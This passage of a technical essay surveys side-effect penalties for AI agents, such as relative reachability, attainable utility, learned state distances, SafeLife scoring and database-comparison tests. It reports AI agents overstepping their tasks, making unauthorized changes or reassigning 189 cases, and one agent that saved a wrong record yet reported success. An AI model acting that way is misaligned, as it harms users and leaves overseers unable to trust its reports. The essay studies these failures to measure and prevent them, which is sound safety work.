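Leaving the shadow out of δ would solve the problem in this room. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), a review of such penalties, traces the advice to use meaningful and not overly detailed features to earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, and describes two limits to it. First, in a chaotic environment, small disturbances grow until they affect even coarse features such as the weather, so nearly every action looks like a large change. Lowering the penalty enough for the agent to act may also allow real damage. Second, a capable agent may predict the consequences of its actions better with more detailed features, and the designer may then lose control over how detailed they are.

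In a comment on *Reversible changes*, a 2019 post by Stuart_Armstrong, michaelcohen proposed inferring the right features from people's behaviour. The method would look for high-level features such that people seem to be pursuing simple functions of them, then penalize irreversible changes in those features. michaelcohen thought this might fit entirely within similarity-based reachability, and it would if δ were a distance between such features. People's behaviour would suggest including whether a vase is knocked over, since many take care to avoid that, and leaving out where a tree's shadow falls, since few arrange their rooms around it. But δ would then contain information about what people want, and the quality of the formula would depend on how well the features were inferred.

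## Learned reachability and learned distances in continuous control

A designer who does not want to choose units and features by hand can train a neural network to compute how far apart two states are, or how reachable one is from the other. Researchers have built several such networks, mostly for simulated robots whose positions and motor commands can take any value in a range. Only one has been tested in published work as part of a penalty closely related to relative reachability, and that test used gridworlds. No published work appears to compute relative reachability with any of the others, so the vase calculations for those put each network into the formula of Krakovna and colleagues.

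### One network for many goals

The gridworld test comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the follow-up paper in which every state is equally likely to be the goal of a later task. The agent receives an extra reward for staying able to do such tasks. For a goal g, the extra reward is proportional to

γ^max(N, N′)

where N is the number of steps to g from the agent's state s, and N′ the number from the baseline state b. The larger number counts, so the agent gains nothing from being closer to the goal than the baseline is. In a deterministic world this equals the smaller of the two reachabilities, which one can rewrite as

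min(R(s; g), R(b; g)) = R(b; g) − max(R(b; g) − R(s; g), 0)

The last term, averaged over all goals, is the relative reachability penalty (RR), so the extra reward is the average reachability from the baseline minus RR. In the two-vase room, breaking vase 1 lowers the extra reward from (1 + 2γ + γ²)/4 to (γ + γ²)/4. This drop of (1 + γ)/4 equals the RR found earlier.

The average reachability from the baseline makes no difference if the agent can't influence the baseline, as with the starting state and inaction baselines. The agent can influence the stepwise baseline, and would have a reason to take sushi off the belt so that later baselines contain more options. The paper uses the inaction baseline for a different reason, which is that under the stepwise baseline, an agent that has left the front door open has no incentive to close it, even if the wind will blow in and knock over a vase.

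The equality fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the noisy robot is still in its baseline state and has to land within a millimetre of a target, which it does on 8% of tries. At γ = 0.99 the reachability of the target is 0.89, so RR would subtract 0.89 from 0.89 and give 0. The average of γ^max(N, N′) is only 0.84, because max(N, N′) is the time taken by the slower of two independent runs. The paper leaves the random case to later work.

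For larger grids, the paper replaces the table of R with one small network. Half of the network turns the agent's state into five numbers, the other half turns the goal into five numbers, and the network combines the two lists to estimate reachability between 0 and 1. The agent stores 100 states it has encountered. After each move, it draws ten of them as goals and adjusts the network for each one. When the agent encounters a state that isn't stored, that state has a 1% chance of replacing a random stored one.

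The tests counted side effects per episode, or interference in the Sushi test, over the last 1,000 episodes of training. Besides the Box and Sushi tests, they included a vase on the shortest path and two Sokoban puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls:

| Version | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
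| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return fails in the coin puzzles because a collected coin never comes back, so the agent can't return to the starting state whatever happens to the boxes. The network does much better, but it gets worse as the puzzles grow. It leaves 12% of the side effects in the Vase test, 22% in the Box test, 27% with two boxes and 35% with three.

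The network adds a new way for two states to count as the same. If its goal half produces the same five numbers for a whole vase and a broken one, losing the whole vase adds no penalty. The penalty also depends on how many of the stored states contain a whole vase. If ten of the 100 do, the penalty for smashing it is about 0.1 on average, and about a third of the time a draw of ten goals includes no whole vase. If 90 do, the average penalty is about 0.9. This is the same k/(k + m) as for the cells, except that k and m now depend on what the agent has seen.

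The network does not remove exact matching either, since the agent still reaches a goal only by being in exactly that state. The noisy robot never returns to a stored position. Almost the only successes the network could learn from are moves whose end point is stored immediately and then drawn as the goal, which happens in about one move in a thousand. Its estimates would therefore stay close to the true value of 0 for every position, and the robot could smash the vase without penalty.

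### Densities and contrastive learning

Some goal-reaching agents get round the zero chance of hitting an exact position by working with probability densities. In 2022, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to estimate these without a hand-made distance. They trained a network to distinguish real futures from random ones. A real future is a state that the agent reached some time after taking action a in state s, with a random delay that is usually short when γ is low and longer when it is high. A random one comes from anywhere in the agent's experience. The best possible output for a candidate state g is

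f(s, a, g) = log(ρ(g | s, a) / p(g))

Here ρ is the density of g at a random moment after s and a, and p is the density of g across all the agent's experience. If e^f is 5, the agent is five times as likely to be near g after this action as at a random moment in its experience. To reach g, the agent picks the action with the highest f. It doesn't need to know p(g), because p(g) is the same for every action.

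Replacing R with ρ in RR would make the penalty depend on the unit of length again. For the noisy robot, the density at a position it aims for is about 40 per metre, or 0.4 per centimetre. Smashing the vase would then have an RR of about 20 if lengths are measured in metres, or 0.2 if they are measured in centimetres.

The ratio ρ/p has no units. If the goals in the average also come from the agent's experience, p cancels out altogether. Leaving the action aside, the penalty becomes

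Σ over all states g of max(ρ(g | b) − ρ(g | s), 0)

with an integral instead of a sum on a continuous line. Statisticians call this the total variation distance between the two sets of futures, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that from the baseline, the vase is still whole at a random future moment with probability h. After the smash that probability is 0. If the debris ends up in the same mix of arrangements either way, and the robot's later positions do too, the penalty for smashing the vase is exactly h. It no longer matters whether the model has nine colours of whole vase or nine kinds of debris, which neither cells nor the similarity formula could achieve.

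However, h depends on the agent's habits. Reachability takes the best policy for each target, but according to Eysenbach and colleagues, their network's output describes the average of the policies that produced the data. For a robot that usually leaves vases alone, h might be 0.95. For a robot that goes on to smash the vase straight away nine times out of ten, h is about 0.1, so worse habits lead to a smaller penalty. Harmless choices can also receive a large penalty. If a robot that enters the kitchen usually stays there for the rest of the day, its futures hardly overlap with those of a robot that stayed in the hall, so the penalty for entering the kitchen is close to 1 even though the robot could walk out again. A permanent log makes the penalty 1 for any action, because futures with different logs never overlap.

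Contrastive agents have improved a great deal since 2022. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research*, released a faster implementation and a set of test tasks called JaxGCRL. On these tasks, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, compared the usual four-layer networks with much deeper ones. The scores are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the simulated robot spent near its goal:

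| Task | Numbers in the observation | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy push | 17 | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged "ant", big maze | 29 | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, open floor | 268 | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 268 | 3 | 159 |

In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid's performance kept improving as network depth increased to 1,024 layers, the most the researchers' computing resources allowed. Training at that depth took 134 hours instead of three. The deep contrastive agents beat all the other methods in eight of ten tasks. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports a further gain from feeding the network short sequences of actions instead of single ones. Sequences of three increased the time at the goal by an average of 111% over the standard method.

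These scores define "near" precisely. For the ant, a run succeeds when the torso is within 0.5 units of the goal, according to *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), which uses the same tasks. The contrastive network can learn without this threshold, but the researchers still need it to test whether the robot has arrived.

The goal also omits most of the state. For the ant, it consists only of the torso's two floor coordinates, so the legs can be in any position. If a vase stood in the maze, the goal would be the same whether or not the vase was broken, and a penalty computed over such goals would be 0 for smashing it, regardless of the network's depth. The method allows goals that include the vase's condition, but someone has to specify them.

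One of the JaxGCRL tasks involves irreversible damage. The ant has to push a box out of its way, and if it pushes the box in the wrong direction, it can never reach the goal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that contrastive learning made some progress on this task, though its success rate was low. The damage changes the density of future torso positions because it blocks the ant's own goal, whereas breaking a vase beside the path would leave that density unchanged.

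### Temporal distance

One can also train a network to estimate how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. This temporal distance depends on the direction of travel. Breaking a vase takes one step, and getting back to a whole vase takes infinitely many. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use a distance d with these properties:

- d(x, x) is 0, and d(x, y) is above 0 for different states.
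- d(x, y) is at most d(x, w) + d(w, y), for any state w on the way (the triangle inequality).
- d(x, y) need not equal d(y, x).

Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric. The version in the paper is the one Myers and others had proposed in 2024, the logarithm of a ratio between two shares of time, so for the best policy

e^(−d(x, y)) = R(x; y)

The right-hand side is discounted reachability under exact matching, so d is 3 log(1/γ) for a goal three steps away and infinite for a goal the agent can never reach. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach note that an agent minimizing this distance is also optimal for a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere.

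A perfect temporal distance therefore leaves the penalty unchanged. A vase glued back together may look almost the same as a whole one, but it is still infinitely far from the whole vase, so smashing the vase still incurs the full penalty. This is an advantage over pixel distance. But a floor with one new scratch is also infinitely far from its old state, and so is a log with one extra entry. For the noisy robot, every exact position other than its present one is infinitely far away, and RR is 0 after the smash, as before.

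Leaving the present moment out of the two shares of time, and counting only later visits, partly solves the noise problem. For a robot whose motors tremble constantly, both shares are then ordinary densities. The density of coming near a position again after starting there is about the same as the density of getting near it from a few metres away. The ratio is close to 1, so the distance is close to 0 for positions the robot can drive to, and still infinite for a whole vase once the vase is broken. RR would be about 0 for the slow move and 1/2 for the smash, as it was for the noise-free robot. However, the distance is no longer a count of steps, and the formula divides by zero for any state that the agent can reach but not return to, such as the ball teetering on a roof.

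A trained network is never a perfect temporal distance, and its errors are where most of the relief from exact matching would come from. After enough drives around the room, a network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs will produce a short distance to a position the robot has never occupied exactly. The same smoothness can produce a short distance from a broken vase to a whole one. For a vase with one whole state and one broken state and γ = 0.99, the consequences are:

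| Learned distance from broken to whole, in steps | R | RR for smashing the vase | Smallest β that protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 200 |

A distance that must be the same in both directions would also produce the last row, because breaking the vase takes one step.

Wang and colleagues observed an error of this sort in a maze where the ant must first move away from its goal to get around a wall. The four-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even when the wall was in between. The 64-layer network's values followed the corridor. A smashed vase poses a similar problem, because the state with the vase intact looks close but the agent can't return to it. The result suggests that a deeper network would make fewer such mistakes, at least where the agent's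 experience includes the detour. However, the ant had bumped into the wall many times in training, and a robot would have to break some vases to learn about them in the same way.

Because of the triangle inequality, one wrong distance can make others wrong. Suppose the network puts a glued vase at a distance of about 0 from a whole one. Getting from shards to a glued vase takes one step, and filling a whole vase with water takes another. The learned distance from shards to a vase full of water is then at most about two steps, although nobody can fill the glued vase. A merged cell created the same false path in a table of R, but here the network's structure guarantees it.

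That structure is useful when the short distances are right. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach prove that if a policy based on a quasimetric is optimal from every state for goals closer than some distance, it is optimal for all goals. In practice, they expect some loss each time the distance to the goal doubles. If success falls by a tenth at each doubling, it is down to 59% of its starting value after five doublings. RR averages over distant states as well as near ones, so such losses would enter both R(b; y) and R(s; y), and would cancel only if they were the same from b and s.

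Wang and colleagues tried a quasimetric version of the network, which improved with depth on some tasks but did poorly in one of the longer ant mazes. Depth also helped little when the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of its own trials. In two of three such tests, going from four layers to 64 made performance much worse. This matters for a side effects penalty because recordings are the obvious way to teach a robot about vases without letting it break any.

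*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) is the closest published attempt at a penalty based on this sort of learned measure. It trains a measure of how irreversible each transition is and subtracts it from the agent's reward. Transitions the agent can reverse should measure 0 and incur no penalty. Like the Estonian robots' test, this penalty applies to single transitions, and unlike RR, it does not depend on how many other states the agent has lost access to.

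More recent tests give some reason for caution about learned reversibility. *REVERSAL-BENCH* compared robots in pairs of tasks with the same layout, one with an irreversible trap and one without. As the traps became harder to escape, every method that learned without outside resets ended up in them, including methods designed for safety. None got stuck in the reversible versions. Policies trained to bring the robot back worked for small deviations, but failed where its motors were too weak for any escape to be possible. Sorstkins and colleagues' estimate of reversibility worked on two small grids, but they left deep networks to future work.

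### Bisimulation distances

Temporal distance keeps every difference that the agent can't undo. Bisimulation distances go the other way and drop every difference that doesn't affect reward. Two states are close if, whatever the agent does, it gets similar rewards now and moves to states that are themselves close:

d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ × W(x′, y′) ]

Here r is the reward, and W is the smallest average distance between the next states x′ and y′ over all ways of pairing their possible outcomes. One can compute d by starting with zero for every pair of states and applying the formula repeatedly.

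This deals well with some of the problems that pixels cause. For example, a tree's shadow moving in the wind has no effect on the robot's reward. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proves that two states are at distance zero if they differ only in such a distraction, provided the distraction changes independently of what the agent does.

The distance is also unaffected by the vase, even though the agent can break it. When the robot's task is to get past the 7-metre mark, two states that differ only in whether the vase is broken earn the same reward for every action and lead to the same positions. The distance between them starts at 0 in the calculation and stays there, because the rewards add nothing and the next states are again pairs that differ only in the vase. The similarity formula gives full credit at a distance of 0, so a robot with a broken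 vase gets full credit for every target with a whole one. UR and RR are therefore both 0 when the robot breaks the vase, and no value of β protects it.

Adding the side effects penalty to the reward doesn't help if the distance calculation starts from zero. The states with the vase intact and broken are then at distance 0, so the penalty for breaking it is 0. The reward is therefore the same in both states, and the next round leaves their distance at 0.

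The distance does rise when the task involves the vase. If the robot earns 1 point per step for as long as the vase holds flowers, whole and broken vases are 1/(1 − γ), or 100, apart at γ = 0.99. If the flowers are worth 0.001 points per step, the distance is 0.1, and a broken vase gets 90% of the credit for a whole one. The distance no longer depends on metres or pixels, but it does depend on the scale of the reward. The penalty was also meant for objects that the reward leaves out, whereas a robot rewarded for keeping flowers in a vase already has a reason not to smash it.

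One might use the rewards of many tasks instead of one. With a separate reward for being in each state, any two different states would be at least 1 apart. This would separate whole vases from broken ones, but it would also separate positions that are almost identical. That restores most of the strictness of exact matching, so the designer would again have to choose which tasks to include.

Calculating the exact distance is too hard for most realistic tasks, and Luo and colleagues tested how well networks approximate it. They compared five distance-based methods with two that don't use distances, on 20 tasks where the agent receives a list of numbers and 14 where it receives images. The distractions included random noise, photographs and videos in the background. The combinations of task and distraction gave 370 configurations, with scores from 0 to 1,000.

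The distances themselves contributed little. A method called RAP did best on most image tasks, but its settings almost switched the distance off. SimSR did best on most of the others, largely because of two other ingredients. One trains the network to predict its own next output, and the other rescales that output to a standard size. DeepMDP, which uses no bisimulation distance, performed about as well as SimSR once the researchers added a similar rescaling step:

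| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, rescaled | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, easy turn | 327 | 955 | 927 |
| Finger, hard turn | 168 | 926 | 885 |
| Walker, run | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Hopper, hop | 31 | 195 | 234 |

A separate network that Luo and colleagues trained on the distance alone filtered out some noise, but less than a network trained only to predict its own next output. Adding the distance to the second network generally did not help.

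Training a network to predict its own next output doesn't force it to record whether the vase is broken either. If the network outputs only the robot's position, it can predict its next output equally well whether or not the vase is broken.

The study's measure of success makes the conflict with side effects explicit. Its "denoising factor" compares two average distances in the network's output: Pos, between states that differ only in the distraction, and Neg, between randomly chosen states. The factor is

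(Neg − Pos)/(Neg + Pos)

and its maximum is 1, when Pos is 0. If one counted the vase as a distraction, as the robot's task reward does, a network would get a perfect score by giving the same output for whole and broken vases. For a side effects penalty that is the worst possible result. Luo and colleagues only used backgrounds and noise that the agent could not affect, so the conflict did not arise in their tests.

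Some of the approximations can give a state a distance above 0 from itself. The MICo distance can do this when the agent or the world behaves randomly. If that distance were 0.5, an agent that had stayed in its baseline state would get a credit of only 0.61 for being there, and an undiscounted UR penalty of 0.39 for doing nothing. The RR penalty would still be 0, because it takes the difference between the baseline's value and the current state's value, and both would be 0.61.

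Luo and colleagues also mention a variant by Rudolph and others that ignores reward and compares states by what the agent's actions can control. In principle this suits the vase better. The robot can't move the tree's shadow, so the shadow wouldn't affect the distance. The robot can knock over a whole vase but not one already in pieces, so those two states would remain distinct. The distance would still depend on which actions the robot has. It might not register a vase that the robot can't touch directly but that will fall if the robot leaves a window open.

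## SafeLife and computer systems: comparing selected contents, not whole states

With a learned distance, a network determines which differences between states matter. People who design tests for side effects usually make this choice themselves, comparing some of the world's contents and ignoring the rest.

### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley based the benchmark in *SafeLife 1.0* on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area, or 1 point for each red cell it removes. Green cells don't affect its reward, and the benchmark tests whether the agent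 leaves them alone.

The benchmark boards measure 26 cells by 26. Even if each cell could only be alive or dead, there would be 2^676 possible boards, or more than 10^203. Some levels also contain spawners, which randomly create yellow living cells next to them at every step. Wainwright and Eckersley note that nearly every state an agent visits in such a level is unique, which makes reachability penalties particularly hard to use.

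Their side effect score therefore doesn't require any board to recur. The benchmark computes it at the end of a run of t steps:

1. It runs a copy of the starting board for t steps without the agent, then records the next 1,000 boards.
2. It also records 1,000 boards that follow the agent's last step.
3. For each type of cell and each position, it finds the share of the 1,000 boards that have that type of cell there. This gives two maps of densities between 0 and 1, one with the agent's interference and one without.
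4. For each type of cell, it computes the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other by moving density around. Moving one unit of density by D cells, counted horizontally and vertically, costs tanh(D/5). This is 0.20 for one cell and 0.76 for five, and it approaches 1 for long distances. If one map has more density in total, adding or removing the difference costs 1 per unit.

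The safety score is the distance for green cells, so 0 is perfect. Suppose a level contains a two-by-two block of green cells, which never changes by itself. If the agent destroys it, the score is 4. If an identical block ends up one cell to the right, half of it overlaps the old position. The other two units of density have to move two cells each, so the score is 2 × tanh(0.4), or 0.76.

A green "blinker" is a row of three living cells that becomes a column of three at the next step and then a row again. Averaged over 1,000 boards, its centre has a density of 1, and each of the four positions around the centre has a density of 1/2. If the agent's interference delays the blinker by one step, it is a row whenever it would have been a column. Comparing single boards from the same moment would give a score of 0.76, but the actual score is 0 because the average densities are identical.

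The score also does not depend on the timing of one blinker relative to another. Two blinkers that start in step are always both rows or both columns. If one falls a step behind, the pair alternates between two arrangements that never occur on the untouched board. Under exact matching, the two recordings have no board state in common, but the score is still 0 because it averages each position separately.

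This averaging works well for the yellow cells around a spawner. If the agent walks through them, they soon grow back in a different arrangement with similar densities. Chance still makes the two maps differ slightly, even if the agent does nothing. With 1,000 boards, the distance due to chance is about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of boards.

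The safety score covers only green cells, so it doesn't count a crate the agent has wedged in a corner, which is the damage the Box test was designed to detect. The score also measures what has changed, not what the agent can still do. If the agent could restore a green block it had destroyed, undiscounted RR would be 0, but the score would still be 4.

Wainwright and Eckersley advise against training agents on the score, since the agents would then learn the test instead of learning to avoid side effects in general. They trained their own agents with a simpler penalty, β for every cell that differs from its starting value, leaving out the agent and its goals. In levels with red cells to remove and spawners nearby, the results were:

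| β | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Each number is a fraction of the highest possible value, and yellow side effects are about 0.1 even without interference. A penalty of 0.5 made the agent slightly safer for green cells but led it to destroy nearly all the yellow ones, because each new yellow cell took the board further from its starting state. An agent that took sushi off a conveyor belt had a similar incentive. With a penalty of 1.5, the agent did almost nothing.

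### One learned reward in place of every pair of states

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the attainable utility penalty on four SafeLife tasks. They decided against relative reachability because the computation needed to estimate reachability in the obvious way grows with the square of the number of states, which for a billion boards is 10^18 pairs.

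Their penalty for taking action a in state s is

(β/n) × Σ over n auxiliary rewards of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, noop)|

where Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward of kind i that the agent can expect to collect after taking that action. The penalty compares acting with doing nothing, and counts gains as well as losses. Since it depends on how the action changes Q, the designer doesn't have to say when two boards are the same.

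Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward, which they learned rather than designed by hand. They had an agent move at random for 100,000 steps, and trained a network to compress each image of the board into one number and another network to roughly redraw the image from that number. The number served as the auxiliary reward. They then trained a further network for a million steps to learn Q for this reward, before training the agent on the task with the penalty.

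They compared this agent with one that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

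A third agent was penalized for cells that differed from the starting board. It caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility agent when removing red cells and when creating patterns among many green cells, but it earned less reward on both tasks. On boards with spawners, it usually earned no reward.

It is unclear why one auxiliary reward was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces how much an agent can achieve for a wide range of rewards, so almost any reward would detect it. But four or eight rewards gave worse results than one, which surprised them. They also tried a random formula applied to a shrunken image. This removed 48% of PPO's side effects in the levels with spawners but only slightly reduced them elsewhere. The main tests used the levels the agents had trained on. In a separate test with a new level every episode, even the worst setting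 of the penalty caused fewer side effects than PPO.

Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty is small for actions the agent can quickly undo. If the agent is certain to get from one state to another in k steps, and back again in k steps, the most that it can collect of any reward between 0 and 1 changes by at most

(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.97, the value they used, this is 2.9 for three steps, out of a maximum of 33. The proof relies on returning to exactly the same state, so it has little bearing on levels with spawners, where states rarely recur. The penalty still removed most of the side effects there, presumably because the networks gave similar values to similar boards. As with learned distances, these similar values could also hide real damage.

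*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends the method by allowing any scoring function in place of Q and adjusting the penalty's weight while the agent runs.

### Databases and files

The state of a computer consists of discrete values that a program can copy perfectly, so it has no equivalent of a noisy motor. But clocks and logs leave permanent traces, which make both UR and RR saturate. Several recent tests of software agents therefore compare selected contents before and after a run. These tests judge finished runs and don't compute reachability, but they still need a rule for when two states count as the same.

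Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, test agents on copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, uses customer service and IT support databases. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, have agents operate Windows programs through the screen. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who cite relative reachability as earlier work, examine whether an agent's actions can be undone in the version control system Git and the database SQLite. The last column of the table gives invented examples:

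| Test | What must match | What is ignored | What this lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pysklo and colleagues | All database contents, apart from changes the task requires | Fields such as "updated_at"; notifications and caches | An alert that worries a colleague before the agent reverses the change |
| Khurdi | All database contents, apart from changes the task allows | Timestamps | A case that the agent reassigns and then assigns back |
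| Reintjes and colleagues | Monitored files, database rows and application state | Everything else | A stray file in an unmonitored folder |
| Waghmare and Sufi, Git | Latest commit, staged and working files, unfinished merges | Logs of past branch positions, data no longer in use, index timestamps | A password that stays in the repository after the agent undoes a commit |
| Waghmare and Sufi, SQLite | Table structure and rows | Layout of the database file | Deleted text that remains in the file |

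Some systems are repeatable once timestamps are ignored. Khurdi ran the same actions on five fresh copies of a database, and only the timestamps differed. Requiring everything else to match can still be too strict. In the test by Pysklo and colleagues, the program matches database rows by unique identifiers, and any unexplained change reduces the task's score to zero. If an agent deleted a file and uploaded an identical copy, the copy would normally have a new identifier and count as a side effect, even if the file's owner noticed no difference.

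Comparing too little is a larger problem. In one of Khurdi's tasks, an agent has to reopen an incident report but leave a separate change request alone, because the required approval is missing. The original checker tested only whether the incident was open and the request was still at the same stage. Three models caused damage in 20 runs of this task, and the checker passed 18 of them. In those runs, the agents had altered other fields, such as the description or the closing notes.

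Khurdi's full comparison detects these changes but grades a run by its most severe one. An agent that reassigned 189 cases outside its task got the same "low" grade it would have gotten for reassigning one. UR has the same fault, since it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking several.

Reintjes and colleagues found invalid changes or results in 0% to 35.7% of runs, depending on the model, when experts had written the instructions. GPT-5.4, the model with 0%, completed only one of the 28 tasks, so it had little opportunity to do damage. In one run, another agent saved the wrong insurance number for a dental patient. The record looked plausible and the agent reported success, but the database comparison showed the error.

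Waghmare and Sufi also show why returning to the starting state can be the wrong goal. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased changes that someone else had made since. A comparison with the starting state would not detect this loss, but the inaction baseline would include the other person's changes, so erasing them would count.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of contents matters. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, and ran the recorded code again from the start:

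| What had to match | Runs that matched, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and the checker's verdict | 42 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 |
| Verdict only | 70 |

The remaining run exceeded its resource limits. Most of the mismatches in the first row came from login tokens whose printed expiry times differed. Four runs had real differences in their databases, including different password reset codes, but received the same verdict.

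An agent's options can also differ between two states with identical databases. Liu and Lu compared two replays of one run that had identical database rows. In one replay, the program's latest login token was the same as its first, and in the other it was different. When the program logged out, the service cancelled the latest token, so the program could still use its first token to add a playlist only in the replay where the tokens differed. A table of R that recorded only database rows would merge these two situations, as the coarse camera merged the whole vase with the glued one.

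Comparing only the end of a run lets an agent choose its own route. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 507 business tasks, accepting different sequences of actions if they produce the required final database without extra changes. But the comparison misses an unauthorized change that the agent later reverses.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead checks every successful change against a list of changes the user authorized. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made at least one unauthorized change. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two fit the description. When the request was clear, the rate was 4.1%.

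Listing what an agent may change is much easier than listing everything it must leave alone, so such tests can detect damage that nobody foresaw. But someone has to write a new list for every task.

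## One action under several descriptions: the bucket of water and the painted wall

The same run can pass or fail a test that compares databases or files, depending on which contents the designers chose to compare. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that penalties on irreversible change depend on a similar choice, and that only human preferences can settle it.

### The bucket

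In Armstrong's thought experiment, a robot can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. At the front of the pool stands a bucket of water whose balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The robot's fastest way is to run through the pool and kick the bucket into it.

Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what people care about. If they care only about the rough quantity of water, the robot can dip the bucket into the pool and refill it. If they care about the exact balance of salts, restoring it takes a lot of work. If they care about the exact molecules, the kick is irreversible.

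Armstrong gives no numbers, but the formulas of Krakovna and colleagues show how much the description matters. Suppose refilling the bucket takes two steps, restoring the salt balance takes 200, and γ is 0.99. The state records only the contents of the bucket, and the baseline is the bucket left alone. The penalties for the kick are then:

| States in the model | UR | RR | RR without discounting |
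|---|---|---|---|
| Full; empty | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Full with the right salts; full of pool water; empty | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Full of the original water; full of other water; empty | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the kick saves one point of reward and β is 5, a robot using discounted RR kicks the bucket under the first description but not under the other two. Without discounting, the robot also kicks the salt-balanced bucket, because the damage is repairable.

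The last row treats "the original water" as a single yes-or-no fact. A model that tracked every molecule would reproduce the result for noisy motors, with RR almost 0 and UR at 1, because the robot can reliably keep only one of an enormous number of possible sets of molecules.

Armstrong then imagines three cases. The bucket may hold ordinary water, water that someone has carefully balanced for an industrial purpose, or water from the last bath a much-loved husband took before he died. The kick could be physically identical in all three cases, but the robot should avoid it in the last two.

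Armstrong rejects a policy of having the robot always walk round the bucket, because nearly every action does large, irreversible harm by the standards of some possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Kicking the bucket is the right thing to do when nobody cares about the contents and the kick is valuable, and both of those are human judgements.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to RR, because RR averages over states and so no single state can rule out an action. But averaging also means that RR may barely protect the bath water, which could be one state among a million.

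### Weights and features

Krakovna replied under Armstrong's post that a designer can adjust two settings. The first is β, the weight of the whole penalty against the reward. A low β lets the robot kick the bucket if it is on its way to put out a fire at the other end of the pool. The second is the set of weights on individual states, which can express how much the contents of the bucket matter in themselves.

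Changing β raises or lowers the penalty for all three buckets equally. Weighting the states can make the penalties differ, but only if the model records the relevant difference. If the model's only states are "full" and "empty", no weight on either one protects the salt balance.

Krakovna added that the weights need not come from asking anyone, because a program can infer preferences from the initial state of the world. A vase still standing in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been careful with it. A bucket of old water beside a pool is harder to interpret, since someone may treasure it or may have forgotten to empty it.

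michaelcohen's proposal to infer high-level features from people's behaviour, perhaps within similarity-based reachability, has a related limit. Factory workers who measure and label their water reveal that its salts matter. But most people throw old bath water away, so features learned from people in general would probably leave out whose bath it came from.

Krakovna held that a side effects penalty may use information about human preferences as long as it needs less of this information than learning human values in general would. Armstrong agreed, and thought that knowing part of human preferences would be enough, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

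Two years later, on AXRP, Krakovna was unsure about the bucket example but thought that a useful penalty probably needed some information about human values. Krakovna suggested making the description of the world as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that people care about. A household robot trained on tasks that people set might learn suitable features, such as the colour of a vase, in the higher layers of its neural network. With such features, separate weights might be unnecessary. Krakovna had not tried to implement this.

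If the penalty needs human preferences anyway, a designer could drop it and teach the robot the preferences directly. Krakovna tentatively answered on the podcast that a separate penalty is easier to interpret, since people can see which part of the reward is meant to keep the agent's impact low.

### Descriptions that predict well

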